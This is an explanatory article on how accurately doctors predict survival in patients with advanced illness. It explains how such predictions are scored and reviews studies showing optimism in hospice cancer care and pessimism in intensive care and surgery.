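# Do doctors overestimate survival? Optimism, missed deaths and false alarms in medical prognosis, and how algorithms compare

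## What does it mean for a survival prediction to be wrong?

Prognosis is a forecast of how an illness will turn out. For patients with advanced cancer, failing organs or another incurable disease, it mainly means predicting survival. *End-of-life prognostic models in advanced cancer* (Medlock, Vivat and colleagues, 2026) reports that, although statistical formulas exist, most estimates still come from clinicians' own judgement. A clinician prediction of survival is a doctor's or nurse's estimate, made without a formula, of how long a patient will live or how likely the patient is to survive. *Prognosticating for Adult Patients With Advanced Incurable Cancer* (Chu, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) summarises evidence that in cancer these predictions correlate with actual survival but tend to be too long.

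Survival predictions affect the care patients receive and how they prepare for death. In the United States, patients qualify for hospice, which offers comfort and support rather than attempts at cure, if their estimated life expectancy is six months or less, as Julia Smith explained in a commentary on Christakis and Lamont's *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients* (2000). A doctor who expects a patient to live for years may never mention hospice. Patients also consider how much time they think they have when deciding whether to have another round of chemotherapy, and they need some warning to settle their affairs and say goodbye.

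How often doctors get these forecasts wrong, and in which direction, depends partly on what researchers ask them and how they mark the answers.

### Three questions about one patient

A 71-year-old woman has lung cancer that has spread. If a researcher asks her doctor how long she will live and the doctor says 60 days, that is a temporal prediction. If the researcher asks how likely she is to be alive in 30 days and the doctor says 70%, that is a probabilistic prediction. If the researcher asks whether she will die within 30 days and the doctor says no, because the doctor thinks death is less likely than not, that is a yes/no prediction.

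The surprise question is a looser form of the yes/no format. It asks clinicians whether they would be surprised if a patient died within a stated period. Researchers count "no" as a prediction of death, but Chu and colleagues point out that the question's inventors wanted to get clinicians thinking about palliative care (care aimed at symptoms and quality of life) rather than to obtain a forecast.

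Suppose the woman dies on day 25. The temporal prediction was 35 days too long, and the yes/no prediction was wrong. The 70% prediction is harder to call wrong, because the doctor had allowed a 30% chance of this. *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* (Stone, Chu and colleagues, 2022) describes the same difficulty with a patient who has a 60% chance of dying within four weeks but lives longer. The clinician could claim to have been right either way. A probability describes a group of similar patients, so it has to be tested against the outcomes of a group.

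All these questions concern what the doctor believes, which can differ from what the doctor tells the patient. In *Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer near the End of Life*, Lamont and Christakis (2001) telephoned doctors who had referred cancer patients to hospice and asked for their best estimate of survival, which they called the formulated prognosis. Twenty questions later, they asked what the doctor would say if the patient or family insisted on a figure, which they called the communicated prognosis. Among 300 patients, doctors said they would give the same figure in 37% of cases, a different one in 40% and none in 23%. When the figures differed, the one for the patient was longer 70% of the time. The median formulated prognosis was 75 days, and the median communicated prognosis, when there was one, was 90 days. The doctors were describing what they intended to say, and the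 real conversations may have gone differently. But a patient's memory of what the doctor said is a poor guide to what the doctor thought.

### Scoring a length of time

A prediction of survival time is usually counted as accurate if it falls within 33% of actual survival. The woman lived 25 days, so any prediction from 17 to 33 days would count as accurate, and 60 days is an overestimate. *Disarming the guarded prognosis* (Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues, 2005) calls this "Christakis' criterion", after Christakis and Lamont, whose own paper gives two slightly different versions. Its methods section divides actual survival by predicted survival, while its results section compares the prediction with actual survival. If a doctor predicts 90 days and the patient dies on day 64, the first version gives 64/90 = 0.71, which is accurate, and the second gives 90/64 = 1.41, which is an overestimate.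 The two versions agree when the error is large.

Because the permitted error is a proportion, the rule is stricter for short forecasts than for long ones. In an example from Chu and colleagues, a three-day prediction counts as wrong if the patient dies in under 48 hours, but a three-month prediction can count as accurate even if the patient dies four weeks early. Zhong and Lynn objected to a similar rule in *Commentary (Zhong/Lynn): Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer* (1999), arguing that families may not consider the difference between two days and four a serious mistake. The width of the band is also a choice. When Christakis and Lamont widened theirs to between half and double the actual survival, the share of hospice predictions counted as accurate rose from 20% to 34%.

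Predictions can also score low even when they are neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic overall. Stockler and colleagues asked oncologists in Sydney to estimate the median survival of a group of similar patients, and treated the answer as the prediction for the individual. Half of the 102 patients lived at least as long as predicted, as expected with a median, but only 29% of the predictions fell within 33% of actual survival.

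The explanation is the spread of survival times. In the Sydney group these closely followed an exponential curve, on which half of the remaining patients die in each successive period of the same length. With a median of 12 months, a prediction of 12 months counts as accurate for patients who die between about month 9 and month 18, but on an exponential curve only about 24% of patients do. A doctor who knew only the exact median would therefore fail the test roughly three times in four, with the failures split fairly evenly between predictions that were too long and too short. Detecting optimism requires checking whether many more patients die before the predicted date than after it.

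### Calibration and discrimination

Probabilities have to be tested differently, across groups of patients. A forecaster has good calibration if predicted and observed frequencies agree. For example, about 30% of the patients given a 30% risk of death should die within the forecast period, and forecasts of 10% and 60% should hold up in the same way. Discrimination is the ability to assign higher risks to patients who die sooner than to those who die later, even if the risks themselves are inaccurate. A forecaster can have one without the other, as four invented patients show.

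| Patient | Predicted survival | Actual survival | Predicted risk of death within 30 days | Dead by day 30? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 45 days | 15 days | 40% | Yes |
| Ben | 75 days | 25 days | 25% | Yes |
| Carol | 180 days | 60 days | 10% | No |
| Dev | 360 days | 120 days | 5% | No |

The patients died in exactly the order the forecaster expected, so the ranking is perfect. But every predicted survival is three times too long, and the four risks add up to 0.8 deaths, when two occurred. Errors this large could be bad luck with four patients, but not with four hundred.

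Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, complain that researchers check calibration far less often than discrimination. In their example, two British formulas for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, ranked people almost equally well, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If doctors treated everyone above a 20% risk, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

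The crudest check of calibration compares the average predicted risk of death with the share of patients who die. A forecaster who is too optimistic about half the patients and too pessimistic about the other half can pass this check, because the errors can cancel out. A stricter check makes the same comparison separately at each level of predicted risk, as in the count of the 30% forecasts.

Some studies use the Brier score, which is the average across patients of the squared difference between the forecast probability of survival and the outcome (1 for alive, 0 for dead). The 70% forecast for the woman who died scores 0.49; it would have scored 0.09 had she lived. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Because the score mixes calibration with discrimination, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) describes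 separate assessments of the two as more informative.

Other researchers classify probability forecasts as right or wrong. Perez-Cruz and colleagues, whose study Chu and colleagues describe, counted a forecast as accurate if it gave at least a 70% chance of survival to a patient who lived, or at most a 30% chance to a patient who died. Under this rule a forecast of 50% can never be accurate, even if half the patients who receive it survive. Researchers also can't safely compare the resulting accuracy score with one for temporal predictions. Hui, Kilgore and Nguyen found probabilistic predictions significantly more accurate than temporal ones in *The Accuracy of Probabilistic Versus Temporal Clinician Prediction of Survival* (2011), but warned that they had applied different criteria to the two.

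### The two-by-two table

Yes/no predictions are easier to score because each is either right or wrong, but they can be wrong in two ways. Suppose a doctor predicts whether each of 1,000 patients will die within 30 days, and 200 of them do.

| | Died within 30 days | Alive at 30 days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to die | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Predicted to survive | 120 | 760 | 880 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

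Prevalence is the share of the group that dies within the period, here 200 of 1,000, or 20%. Sensitivity is the share of those deaths that the doctor predicted, here 80 of 200, or 40%. Specificity is the share of survivors whom the doctor predicted would survive, here 760 of 800, or 95%.

Those two measures group patients by what happened to them, but a family hearing the forecast knows only the prediction. Of the 120 patients the doctor predicted would die, 80 did, a positive predictive value of 67%. Of the 880 the doctor predicted would survive, 760 did, a negative predictive value of 86%.

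The same doctor might instead work in a clinic with healthier patients, where only 100 in 1,000 die within 30 days. We assume the doctor still correctly predicts 40% of the deaths and raises a false alarm for 5% of the survivors.

| | 200 deaths in 1,000 | 100 deaths in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 40% (80 of 200) | 40% (40 of 100) |
| Specificity | 95% (760 of 800) | 95% (855 of 900) |
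| Positive predictive value | 67% (80 of 120) | 47% (40 of 85) |
| Negative predictive value | 86% (760 of 880) | 93% (855 of 915) |

The example assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The predictive values change even though the doctor has become neither better nor worse. A prediction of death was right two times in three and is now wrong more often than right, because fewer patients die and more survivors can be mistakenly predicted to die. Predictions of survival are right more often for the same reason. The negative predictive value of 93% is only three percentage points higher than a doctor would get by predicting survival for everybody, because 90% of these patients survive.

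In real clinics, unlike in the example, a group with fewer deaths usually contains a different mix of patients, some of them harder to tell apart. *Model-Based ROC Curve* cautions that this mix can itself change how well a forecaster appears to discriminate.

### Cut-offs and the ROC curve

A doctor who gives a yes-or-no prediction usually has some sense of how likely death is. The cut-off is the predicted risk above which a patient counts as expected to die. Suppose the doctor in the first table had written down a percentage for each of the 1,000 patients, and had used a cut-off of 50%. A researcher with those percentages could choose a different cut-off.

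| Cut-off | Deaths predicted (of 200) | Sensitivity | False alarms (of 800) | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 | 40% | 40 | 5% |
| 25% | 140 | 70% | 160 | 20% |
| 10% | 180 | 90% | 400 | 50% |

The doctor knows no more in the bottom row than in the top one. A lower cut-off catches more deaths but also causes more false alarms. When a study collects only yes-or-no answers, no one else can know which cut-off the doctor used, and the doctor may not know either.

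The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate, which is 1 minus specificity, at every possible cut-off. The area under it, the AUROC, is 0.5 for a forecaster who does no better than chance and 1 for one who ranks patients perfectly. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Joining the three points in the table with straight lines gives an area of about 0.81. Only the order of the forecasts matters, so halving every predicted risk would not change the AUROC. The forecaster for Ann, Ben, Carol and Dev would score 1.

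The same forecasts can look poor or good depending on the measure. In *Performance of clinician prediction of survival in oncology outpatients with advanced cancer* (2022), eight oncologists estimated in weeks how long 200 patients would live. Only 33.5% of the estimates counted as accurate, but 83% correctly indicated whether the patient would survive 12 weeks, with an AUROC of 0.79, a specificity of 90.2% and a sensitivity of 51.4%. Those percentages imply that 37 patients died within 12 weeks and that the oncologists foresaw 19 of the deaths. Predicting that all 200 patients would survive 12 weeks would therefore have been right 81.5% of the time, almost as often as the oncologists were. Although they missed nearly half of the deaths, the oncologists were not optimistic overall, since they underestimated survival in 87 patients and overestimated it in 46.

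## Do doctors overestimate how long dying patients will live?

In most studies of people close to death, doctors predict that patients will live longer than they do. The size of the overestimate varies widely between studies, and within a single study it depends on how researchers summarise the errors. The best-known figure, that doctors overestimate survival about fivefold, comes from Christakis and Lamont's study of hospice patients in Chicago.

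### The Chicago hospice study

For 130 consecutive days in 1996, five hospice programmes in Chicago told researchers about each patient they admitted, and the researchers telephoned the referring doctor for a best guess at how long the patient had to live. The final analysis covered predictions by 343 doctors for 468 patients. About two thirds of the patients had cancer, and the typical patient spent more than half the day in bed.

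Half of the patients died within 24 days. Under the 33% rule, 20% of the predictions were accurate, 63% were too long and 17% were too short. 46% of the patients died at least a month before the predicted date, and 13% died at least a month after it. These results probably make the doctors look slightly more accurate than they were, because another 117 patients died before the researchers could obtain a prediction. Those patients had some of the shortest survival times, for which predictions are most likely to be too long.

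Christakis and Lamont also looked for traits associated with error and found few. Predictions were too long for 67% of cancer patients, 64% of AIDS patients and 51% of other patients. Oncologists' predictions were too pessimistic 9% of the time, compared with 27% for specialists in other branches of internal medicine. Three quarters of the doctors described themselves as optimists, but this made no important difference to their accuracy.

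After adjustment for other traits, more experienced doctors made more accurate predictions. Among the most experienced quarter, the odds of an optimistic rather than an accurate prediction were 63% lower, and the odds of a pessimistic one were 78% lower. Doctors who had known the patient longer did worse, with the odds of a prediction that was too short rising by 12% for each extra year of acquaintance. Christakis and Lamont suggested that less personally invested doctors might predict better, although the 12% figure applies only to pessimistic predictions.

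Some of these associations are statistically weak. The paper's abstract describes specialists outside oncology as "326% more likely" than general internists to be too pessimistic, but the odds ratio was 3.26, which means their odds were 226% higher. Its confidence interval runs from 1.01 to 10.7, so the true difference could be close to nothing. The analysis included 15 traits and two kinds of error, so one or two results this strong would be expected by chance.

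### Was it really a factor of five?

The abstract also reports that doctors overestimated survival "by a factor of 5.3". To get this figure, Christakis and Lamont divided each patient's predicted survival by their actual survival and averaged the results.

Averaging the ratio of predicted to actual survival exaggerates overestimates, because an overestimate can push the ratio into the dozens while an underestimate can only bring it between 0 and 1. Suppose a doctor predicts 30 days for two patients, and one dies on day 3 while the other lives 300 days. The ratios are 10 and 0.1, which average 5.05. That looks like a fivefold overestimate, even though one prediction was ten times too long and the other ten times too short.

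Even an unbiased forecaster would therefore look optimistic. Suppose a forecaster predicts 24 days for every patient in a group where half die within 24 days and survival follows an exponential curve. Half the patients outlive the prediction, yet the average ratio of predicted to actual survival, counted in whole days, is about 2.5. The 13% of patients who die in the first five days account for about 60% of that average, because a patient who dies on day 1 has a ratio of 24.

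Medians are less sensitive to a few very early deaths. *A systematic review of physicians' survival predictions in terminally ill cancer patients* (Glare, Virik and colleagues, 2003) gives a median prediction of 77 days and a median survival of 24 days for the 326 cancer patients in the Chicago study, a ratio of about 3.2. Christakis and Lamont's own results also show overestimation when a wider range of predictions counts as accurate. Of all the predictions in their study, 55% were more than twice as long as the patient's actual survival, and only 11% were less than half as long.

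The ratio of predicted to actual survival is usually smaller when it compares means instead of medians, because patients who live a long time contribute most of the days. In *Are we better a decade later in the accuracy of survival prediction*, four radiation oncologists at a Toronto clinic predicted survival for 172 patients with advanced cancer between 2014 and 2017. The median prediction was 28.5 weeks and the median survival was 12.9 weeks, a ratio of 2.2. The means were 45.7 and 26.8 weeks, a ratio of 1.7. The 31 patients who lived more than a year accounted for at least a third of all the weeks lived, and the predictions for them were almost exactly right on average.

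The Chicago doctors were optimistic on every available measure, but their typical forecast is better described as about three times too long than as five times too long.

### Late dates, but roughly the right order

Glare and colleagues checked whether the Chicago pattern held elsewhere. They found 17 studies of terminally ill cancer patients and obtained individual predictions from eight, including the Chicago study. They compared these 1,563 predictions with actual survival.

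The median prediction was 42 days, and the median survival was 29. Doctors' predictions were within a week of actual survival for 25% of patients and within four weeks for 61%. They overestimated survival by at least four weeks for 27% of patients and underestimated it by that much for 12%. Predictions were too long overall in seven of the eight studies. The exception was a small British study from 1985, in which doctors predicted a median of 81 days and patients lived a median of 120.

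The pooled ratio of 1.4 is a much smaller overestimate than the Chicago figure, largely because two thirds of the patients came from three Italian studies. In those studies, the median prediction was 42 days and the median survival 32 or 33. In a British study of 50 patients, the median prediction was 56 days and the median survival 14, a fourfold overestimate. Glare and colleagues considered the studies too different for a full meta-analysis and rated all eight as at some risk of bias. Their pooled ratio would have been different with another mix of patients and doctors.

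They also grouped patients by what the doctor had predicted. For predictions of up to six months, median survival rose roughly in line with the prediction, but no more than one patient in four lived longer than predicted. If the predictions had been accurate medians, about half would have. Predictions longer than six months had no predictive value.

Despite this optimism, doctors were fairly good at telling who would die sooner. The rank correlation between predicted and actual survival was 0.60, where 0 means the two orders are unrelated and 1 means they are the same. In a subset of 981 Italian patients, the doctors' predictions explained 51% of the variation in survival. Glare and colleagues calculated this on a logarithmic scale, on which predicting 20 days instead of 10 is as large an error as predicting 200 instead of 100.

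Without the doctor's prediction, a formula combining appetite loss, breathlessness, blood transfusion, steroid use and the Karnofsky score (a rating of how well a patient manages everyday activities) explained only 35% of the variation. The doctor's prediction alone explained 51%, and adding such factors to it raised this to only 54%. The doctors had apparently already taken most of this information into account, along with other things the formula lacked. Their predictions were also more informative for sicker patients, explaining 46% of the variation among those with the lowest Karnofsky scores and 24% among those with the highest.

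Glare and colleagues concluded that doctors' predictions "have discriminatory ability even if they are miscalibrated". The forecaster for Ann, Ben, Carol and Dev was an extreme case of this.

Patients in the pooled data typically lived about 30% less time than predicted, but Glare and colleagues advised against correcting for this by multiplying every forecast by 0.7. That correction would be far too small for the Chicago doctors and would make the 1985 British predictions worse. It also would not reduce the scatter around the predictions. In a commentary on Christakis and Lamont, the psychiatrist Colin Murray Parkes wrote that halving all the Chicago predictions would have made them only "marginally more accurate".

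### Does any profession do better?

In *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care*, White, Reid and colleagues (2016) widened the search to patients with any diagnosis and clinicians of any profession. They found 42 studies with more than 12,000 predictions. When clinicians had to choose from a list of survival periods, the share of correct answers ranged from 23% to 78%. The number of options does not explain this range, since two studies that each offered two options reported 78% and 32%.

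White and colleagues thought the studies varied too much to combine. They noted that pooling them as Glare and colleagues had would give a median prediction of 44 days and a median survival of 25 days, an overestimate of nearly twofold, but they urged caution about that figure.

Among studies that asked for a length of time, the reported differences between median predicted and median actual survival range from 86 days too short to 93 days too long. The 86-day underestimate is almost certainly a mistake. It comes from an entry for 739 patients in Toronto that lists a median prediction of 25 days and a median survival of 111 days. The original paper, *Accuracy of survival prediction by palliative radiation oncologists* (2005), does give a median survival of 111 days (15.9 weeks), but it also reports that predictions were on average 12.3 weeks too long and describes the doctors as overly optimistic.

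The 25 is most likely a number of weeks. The prediction would then be 175 days, an overestimate of about two months instead of the apparent underestimate. This would also be consistent with the median prediction of 28.5 weeks at the same clinic a decade later.

Another entry seems to have the opposite problem. White and colleagues list a median survival of 21 days for the 1985 British study, but say the middle half of its patients lived between 43 and 180 days, which is impossible because the median must fall within that range. Glare and colleagues give the median as 120 days, so the 60-day overestimate should be a 39-day underestimate.

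The two corrections cancel out, so the count is still 13 overestimates and five underestimates. But they make the evidence for pessimism look weaker, because the largest underestimate shrinks from 86 days to 39 and the other four are two weeks or less.

The 2005 Toronto results also show that sorting patients by how long they lived can mislead. Predictions were 21.9 weeks too long for patients who died within 12 weeks, and 23.0 weeks too short for those who lived more than a year. Anyone who can't foresee exact dates of death will make errors of this kind, because patients who died unexpectedly early fall into the first group and those who lived unexpectedly long fall into the last. The errors therefore don't mean that the doctors were optimistic about patients who looked very ill and pessimistic about those who looked well. Grouping patients by predicted survival, as Glare and colleagues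 did, avoids the problem.

White and colleagues found 17 studies that compared clinicians, and no group was consistently the most accurate. Seven of the studies found no difference. In one, oncologists and nurses did better than general practitioners, while in another the general practitioners seemed to do better than hospital doctors. More experienced doctors were more accurate in studies from Chicago and Italy, but not in several others. In one study, nurses were more accurate if they had assessed the patient within the previous 24 hours.

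Shahzad, Baracos and colleagues published a larger comparison in 2026, *Multidisciplinary clinical prediction of survival of patients attending Palliative Radiation Oncology*. They analysed 2,776 predictions by 11 groups of staff and trainees at a cancer centre in Edmonton, Canada, and counted a prediction as correct if it was within either 30 days or 30% of actual survival. By this more generous rule, 31% were correct, 47% were too long and 22% were too short.

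Every group was too optimistic overall, but by different amounts. Pharmacists predicted a median of 365 days for patients who lived a median of 152. Palliative care doctors predicted a median of 120 days for patients who lived a median of 91. Their predictions were correct 41% of the time, too long 38% of the time and too short 21% of the time. Their patients were closer to death than those in the radiotherapy clinic, which may have made prediction easier. However, most of the differences between professions remained after adjusting for cancer type, sex and length of survival. The predictions date from 2010 to 2014, and patients with advanced cancer have generally lived longer since then.

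### Newer groups, and the patients left out

Japanese studies show a similar tendency to overestimate survival. Chu and colleagues summarise a study of 2,036 patients with advanced cancer, in which 35% of predictions were accurate and 45% were too long. The rank correlation between predicted and actual survival was 0.69. In *Combined Use of Clinician Prediction of Survival and the Palliative Prognostic Index*, Shiraishi, Kimura and colleagues (2026) examined a Kitakyushu hospital's records of 357 patients whose cancer treatment had ended. Doctors had predicted a median survival of 45 days, but the patients lived a median of 26. Doctors with at least ten years' experience did no better than those with less.

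But Shiraishi and colleagues included only patients with a known date of death. They left out 108 others because they could not establish whether or when those patients had died. If some of them lived a long time, the doctors were less optimistic than they appear.

Counting only patients who have died can make doctors' overestimates look larger. *Validation of a Predictive Model for Survival in Patients With Advanced Cancer* (Chow, James and colleagues, 2011) describes an earlier analysis of a North American trial in patients with breast or prostate cancer that had spread to their bones. Among the 618 patients who had died, the median predicted survival was 12 months and the median actual survival was 6.5 months, a ratio of 1.8. Among all 908 patients in the trial, the median prediction was also 12 months, but the median survival was 42 weeks, or 9.7 months, a ratio of about 1.2.

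| Patients | Source | Median predicted | Median actual | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago hospices, cancer only | Glare and colleagues | 77 days | 24 days | 3.2 |
| Eight studies pooled | Glare and colleagues | 42 days | 29 days | 1.4 |
| Toronto, 2014–2017 | *Are we better a decade later in the accuracy of survival prediction* | 28.5 weeks | 12.9 weeks | 2.2 |
| Edmonton, 2010–2014 | Shahzad and colleagues | 180 days | 122 days | 1.5 |
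| Kitakyushu, 2020–2025 | Shiraishi and colleagues | 45 days | 26 days | 1.7 |
| North American trial, all patients | Chow and colleagues | 12 months | 9.7 months | 1.2 |

All the patients in this table had cancer, and most were within months of death. *Accuracy of clinical predictions of prognosis at the end-of-life* (Orlovic, Droney and colleagues, 2023), the largest study of survival predictions, covers a much broader group. It used the urgent care records of 98,187 people in London, which ambulance crews and other staff could consult if a patient's condition changed suddenly. Only 28% of these people had cancer, and clinicians expected more than half to live for at least a year.

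The clinicians had chosen between "days", "weeks", "months", "year" and "years". The records did not define these words, so Orlovic and colleagues set the boundaries themselves at under 14 days, 14 to 59 days, 60 to 364 days, and a year or more. By these definitions, 62% of the predictions were right, while 23% of the patients died sooner than predicted and 15% lived longer. Stone and colleagues found almost the same share of correct predictions for British teams choosing between days, weeks and months or more.

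Those totals suggest that doctors were mildly optimistic, but they depend heavily on how many patients were in each category, because a prediction of a year or more can only be wrong by being too long and a prediction of days can only be wrong by being too short.

| Prediction | Patients | Died sooner | Died or survived as predicted | Lived longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 3,260 | – | 74% | 26% |
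| Weeks | 12,457 | 35% | 32% | 33% |
| Months | 27,123 | 30% | 32% | 37% |
| A year or more | 55,347 | 17% | 83% | – |

Among the 42,840 patients whom clinicians expected to die within a year, 30% died sooner than predicted and 35% lived longer, so the predictions were slightly more often too pessimistic than too optimistic.

Some of the patients still alive at the end of the study had been followed for less than a year, and the paper does not explain how they were classified. Counting them as having survived for at least a year would make clinicians look more pessimistic than they were. This is probably not a large problem. Accuracy was no different when Orlovic and colleagues left out records created after the COVID-19 pandemic began in March 2020, which would have removed nearly all of these patients. It is also unknown what clinicians would have predicted for the patients in another 10,237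 records, which had no usable prediction and were left out of the analysis. Of these patients, 82% had died, compared with 51% of those in the analysis.

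## Where does the optimism disappear or turn into pessimism?

Lamont and Christakis (1999) reviewed the early hospice studies in *Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer* and concluded that doctors typically predicted patients would live about twice as long as they did. Zhong and Lynn challenged this with data from SUPPORT, a large American study in which doctors estimated seriously ill hospital patients' chances of surviving two months and six months.

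Zhong and Lynn analysed 484 doctors' survival estimates for 1,757 patients who had advanced colon cancer, advanced lung cancer, or cancer together with the failure of several organs. The average estimate was almost identical to the share of patients who survived, at both two and six months. For each diagnosis, the average was within 9% of actual survival, sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

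The doctors' six-month estimates often differed from those of a statistical model developed on 4,301 SUPPORT patients, but they were about as likely to be lower as higher. The patients in SUPPORT were more optimistic than their doctors. Of those with lung or colon cancer whose doctors gave them less than a 10% chance of living six months, 43% put their own chance at 90% or more, according to *Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer*.

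Averages can match because errors cancel out, and Zhong and Lynn did not report how patients given a 20% chance fared compared with those given 80%. But their results are hard to reconcile with a general tendency to overestimate survival.

They suggested several reasons for the contrast with the hospice studies. Doctors might make proportionally larger errors when all the patients are very close to death. They might be better at judging the chance of surviving to a given date than at estimating how long a patient will live. Or survival might be easier to predict for hospital patients, or for people with these three conditions.

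### Outpatients with longer to live

Stockler and colleagues used a stricter test of calibration. Besides the median, or typical case, the Sydney oncologists estimated a worst case that 90% of similar patients would outlive and a best case that only 10% would outlive. With perfect calibration, 10% of the patients would die before their worst case and 10% would outlive their best case. The actual figures were 10% and 17%. Half the patients lived at least as long as their typical case, so the only sign of bias was that the best cases were slightly too short.

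Stockler and colleagues also grouped patients by how long the oncologist had predicted they would live. In all seven groups, with predictions from about three months to about three years, median survival was close to the prediction. The groups were small, with 9 to 31 patients each. The oncologists had recorded estimates for only 102 of the 205 patients with incurable cancer, and Stockler and colleagues thought these were probably the more straightforward cases.

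Under the 33% rule, if survival followed an exponential curve, forecasts from someone who knew the exact medians would be too long 41% of the time and too short 35% of the time. In Sydney, 35% of forecasts were too long and 39% too short, which is close to balanced. The eight South Korean oncologists in *Performance of clinician prediction of survival in oncology outpatients with advanced cancer*, a 2022 study of 200 outpatients, were pessimistic, with 23.0% of forecasts too long and 43.5% too short.

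Yet they missed almost half of the deaths within 12 weeks. We can use the published percentages to calculate how many deaths they predicted by each date.

| Period | Deaths predicted | Deaths that occurred | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 35 | 37 | 51.4% | 90.2% |
| 24 weeks | 108 | 76 | 84.2% | 64.5% |
| 36 weeks | 121 | 110 | 82.7% | 66.7% |
| 48 weeks | 170 | 128 | 96.1% | 34.7% |

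The oncologists predicted nearly the right number of deaths by 12 weeks, but they had trouble telling which patients would die, and 16 of the 35 they expected to die were still alive. They predicted a third more deaths by 48 weeks than occurred.

The entry rules probably account for some of that pessimism. Patients could join only if their oncologist expected them to live at least a month but less than a year. A group chosen for its short forecasts includes some patients whose forecasts were short by mistake, and these patients tend to live longer than predicted, an effect known as regression to the mean. The study also left out patients who were expected to live for more than a year, some of whom may have died early. The oncologists might have looked less pessimistic if the study had followed all their patients.

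The oncologists were still too optimistic about some patients. Those who died much sooner than predicted had reported more pain, nausea, breathlessness and loss of appetite when they joined the study. If the oncologists had taken full account of these symptoms, patients who had them would have been no more likely than others to die earlier than predicted.

### Intensive care and surgery

The clearest examples of pessimism come from outside cancer care. Boeck, Pargger and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective and objective survival prediction in mechanically ventilated critically ill patients*, followed 961 people on ventilators in Austria, France and Switzerland. They asked a nurse, a junior doctor and a senior doctor to estimate each patient's chance of surviving 28 days. When the estimate was between 0 and 60%, actual survival was about 20 percentage points higher. For example, roughly 40%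 of the patients given a 20% chance survived.

The pattern was similar for doctors and nurses, for medical and surgical patients, and across hospitals. All three groups of staff could tell higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, with an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.78, so an inability to do this does not explain the pattern. If low survival estimates led doctors to withdraw treatment, and some patients died as a result, the estimates were even more pessimistic than they appeared.

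Regression to the mean could produce part of this gap, because random error makes some of the lowest estimates too low. But it should also make the highest estimates too high, and those were fairly accurate.

An older British study gives firmer evidence because it reports an average over all its patients. *Implications of prognostic pessimism in patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease* (Wildman, Sanderson and colleagues, 2007) studied 832 people admitted to intensive care and high dependency units with a severe flare-up of asthma or of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. On average, the admitting doctors predicted that 49% would survive 180 days, and 62% did. For the fifth of patients with the lowest estimates, the doctors predicted 10% survival and 40% survived. Regression to the mean may have widened the gap in that lowest fifth,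 but it can't explain the 13-point gap across all patients.

Doctors had presumably already refused to admit some patients they considered hopeless. Wildman and colleagues argue that pessimism about those patients was probably even greater, and that doctors were turning away some people who would have survived.

Surgeons also tend to expect too many deaths. *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes* (Yang, Mullan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies, six of which allowed a comparison of predicted and actual operative deaths (mostly meaning deaths within 30 days). In five of the six, surgeons predicted 1.5 to 2.2 times as many deaths as occurred. The exception used written descriptions of only 30 cases.

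Some of the excess may not be due to the surgeons' judgement. In three of the five studies, all of heart surgery, a statistical formula also overestimated deaths, by 22% to 30%. Those patients may have done better than past experience suggested. But in each of the three, the surgeons overestimated deaths by more than the formula did, by 54% to 97%.

The same estimates can look pessimistic or optimistic, depending on the period over which researchers count deaths. Two of the heart surgery studies asked surgeons for a risk of death without specifying a period. In the larger one, which covered 5,099 patients, the surgeons' estimates were 1.64 times the share who died within 30 days but only 0.76 times the share who died within a year. Yang and colleagues suggest that surgeons asked about the operation may also be thinking of later deaths.

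A study of leg amputations avoided this ambiguity by asking separately about 30 days and one year. Consultants still predicted 1.81 times as many deaths as occurred within 30 days, and 1.24 times as many within a year. So a clear deadline does not remove the pessimism, at least for this operation. Surgeons were not consistently pessimistic about complications. Of six studies, two found their forecasts about right, two too low and two too high.

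### Does the question make the difference?

Doctors in the hospice studies estimated how long patients would live, while doctors in SUPPORT estimated probabilities of survival. This difference could explain why only the hospice doctors looked optimistic. Doctors' probabilities were also well calibrated in PiPS2, a British study of people with advanced cancer.

But the format does not determine which way the errors go. The oncologists in Sydney and South Korea gave lengths of time and were not optimistic overall, while the intensive care staff gave probabilities and were pessimistic. Within SUPPORT, doctors were balanced about cancer but pessimistic about severe COPD. Wildman and colleagues cite an analysis of the COPD patients in which doctors tended to give lower chances of survival than a statistical model did.

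The wording of a question about time may still matter. A doctor asked "How long will this patient live?" could answer with either the median or the mean. A few patients live much longer than the rest, which pulls the mean above the median. If survival follows an exponential curve, the mean is 1.44 times the median, and 63% of patients die before reaching it. A doctor who correctly estimated the mean would seem to overestimate survival by 44% when judged against the median.

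That is about the size of the overestimate in the eight studies that Glare and colleagues pooled, but far too small to explain the threefold overestimate for the Chicago cancer patients. It doesn't fully fit the pooled studies either, because 37% of patients should outlive a correct mean, and no more than a quarter outlived the doctors' predictions of up to six months. Stockler and colleagues removed the ambiguity by asking for the median, though they acknowledged that asking how long "this patient" would survive might have produced different answers.

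### Is it closeness to death?

Among cancer patients, doctors seem less optimistic when patients have longer to live. The Chicago hospice patients lived a median of 24 days, compared with 12 months for the Sydney patients and 7.6 months for the South Korean ones. Stockler and colleagues also describe a study of 39 patients who lived a median of 14 months. In that study, 38% of oncologists' predictions were too long and 31% were too short, again close to the benchmark for an unbiased forecaster.

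The pattern has exceptions even in cancer. In the North American trial described by Chow and colleagues, patients lived a median of 9.7 months, and the predictions were still too long by a factor of about 1.2. These studies also differ in their doctors, not only in how close the patients were to death. Stockler and colleagues point out that many of the Chicago doctors were generalists, who were less familiar with advanced cancer than the oncologists in Sydney.

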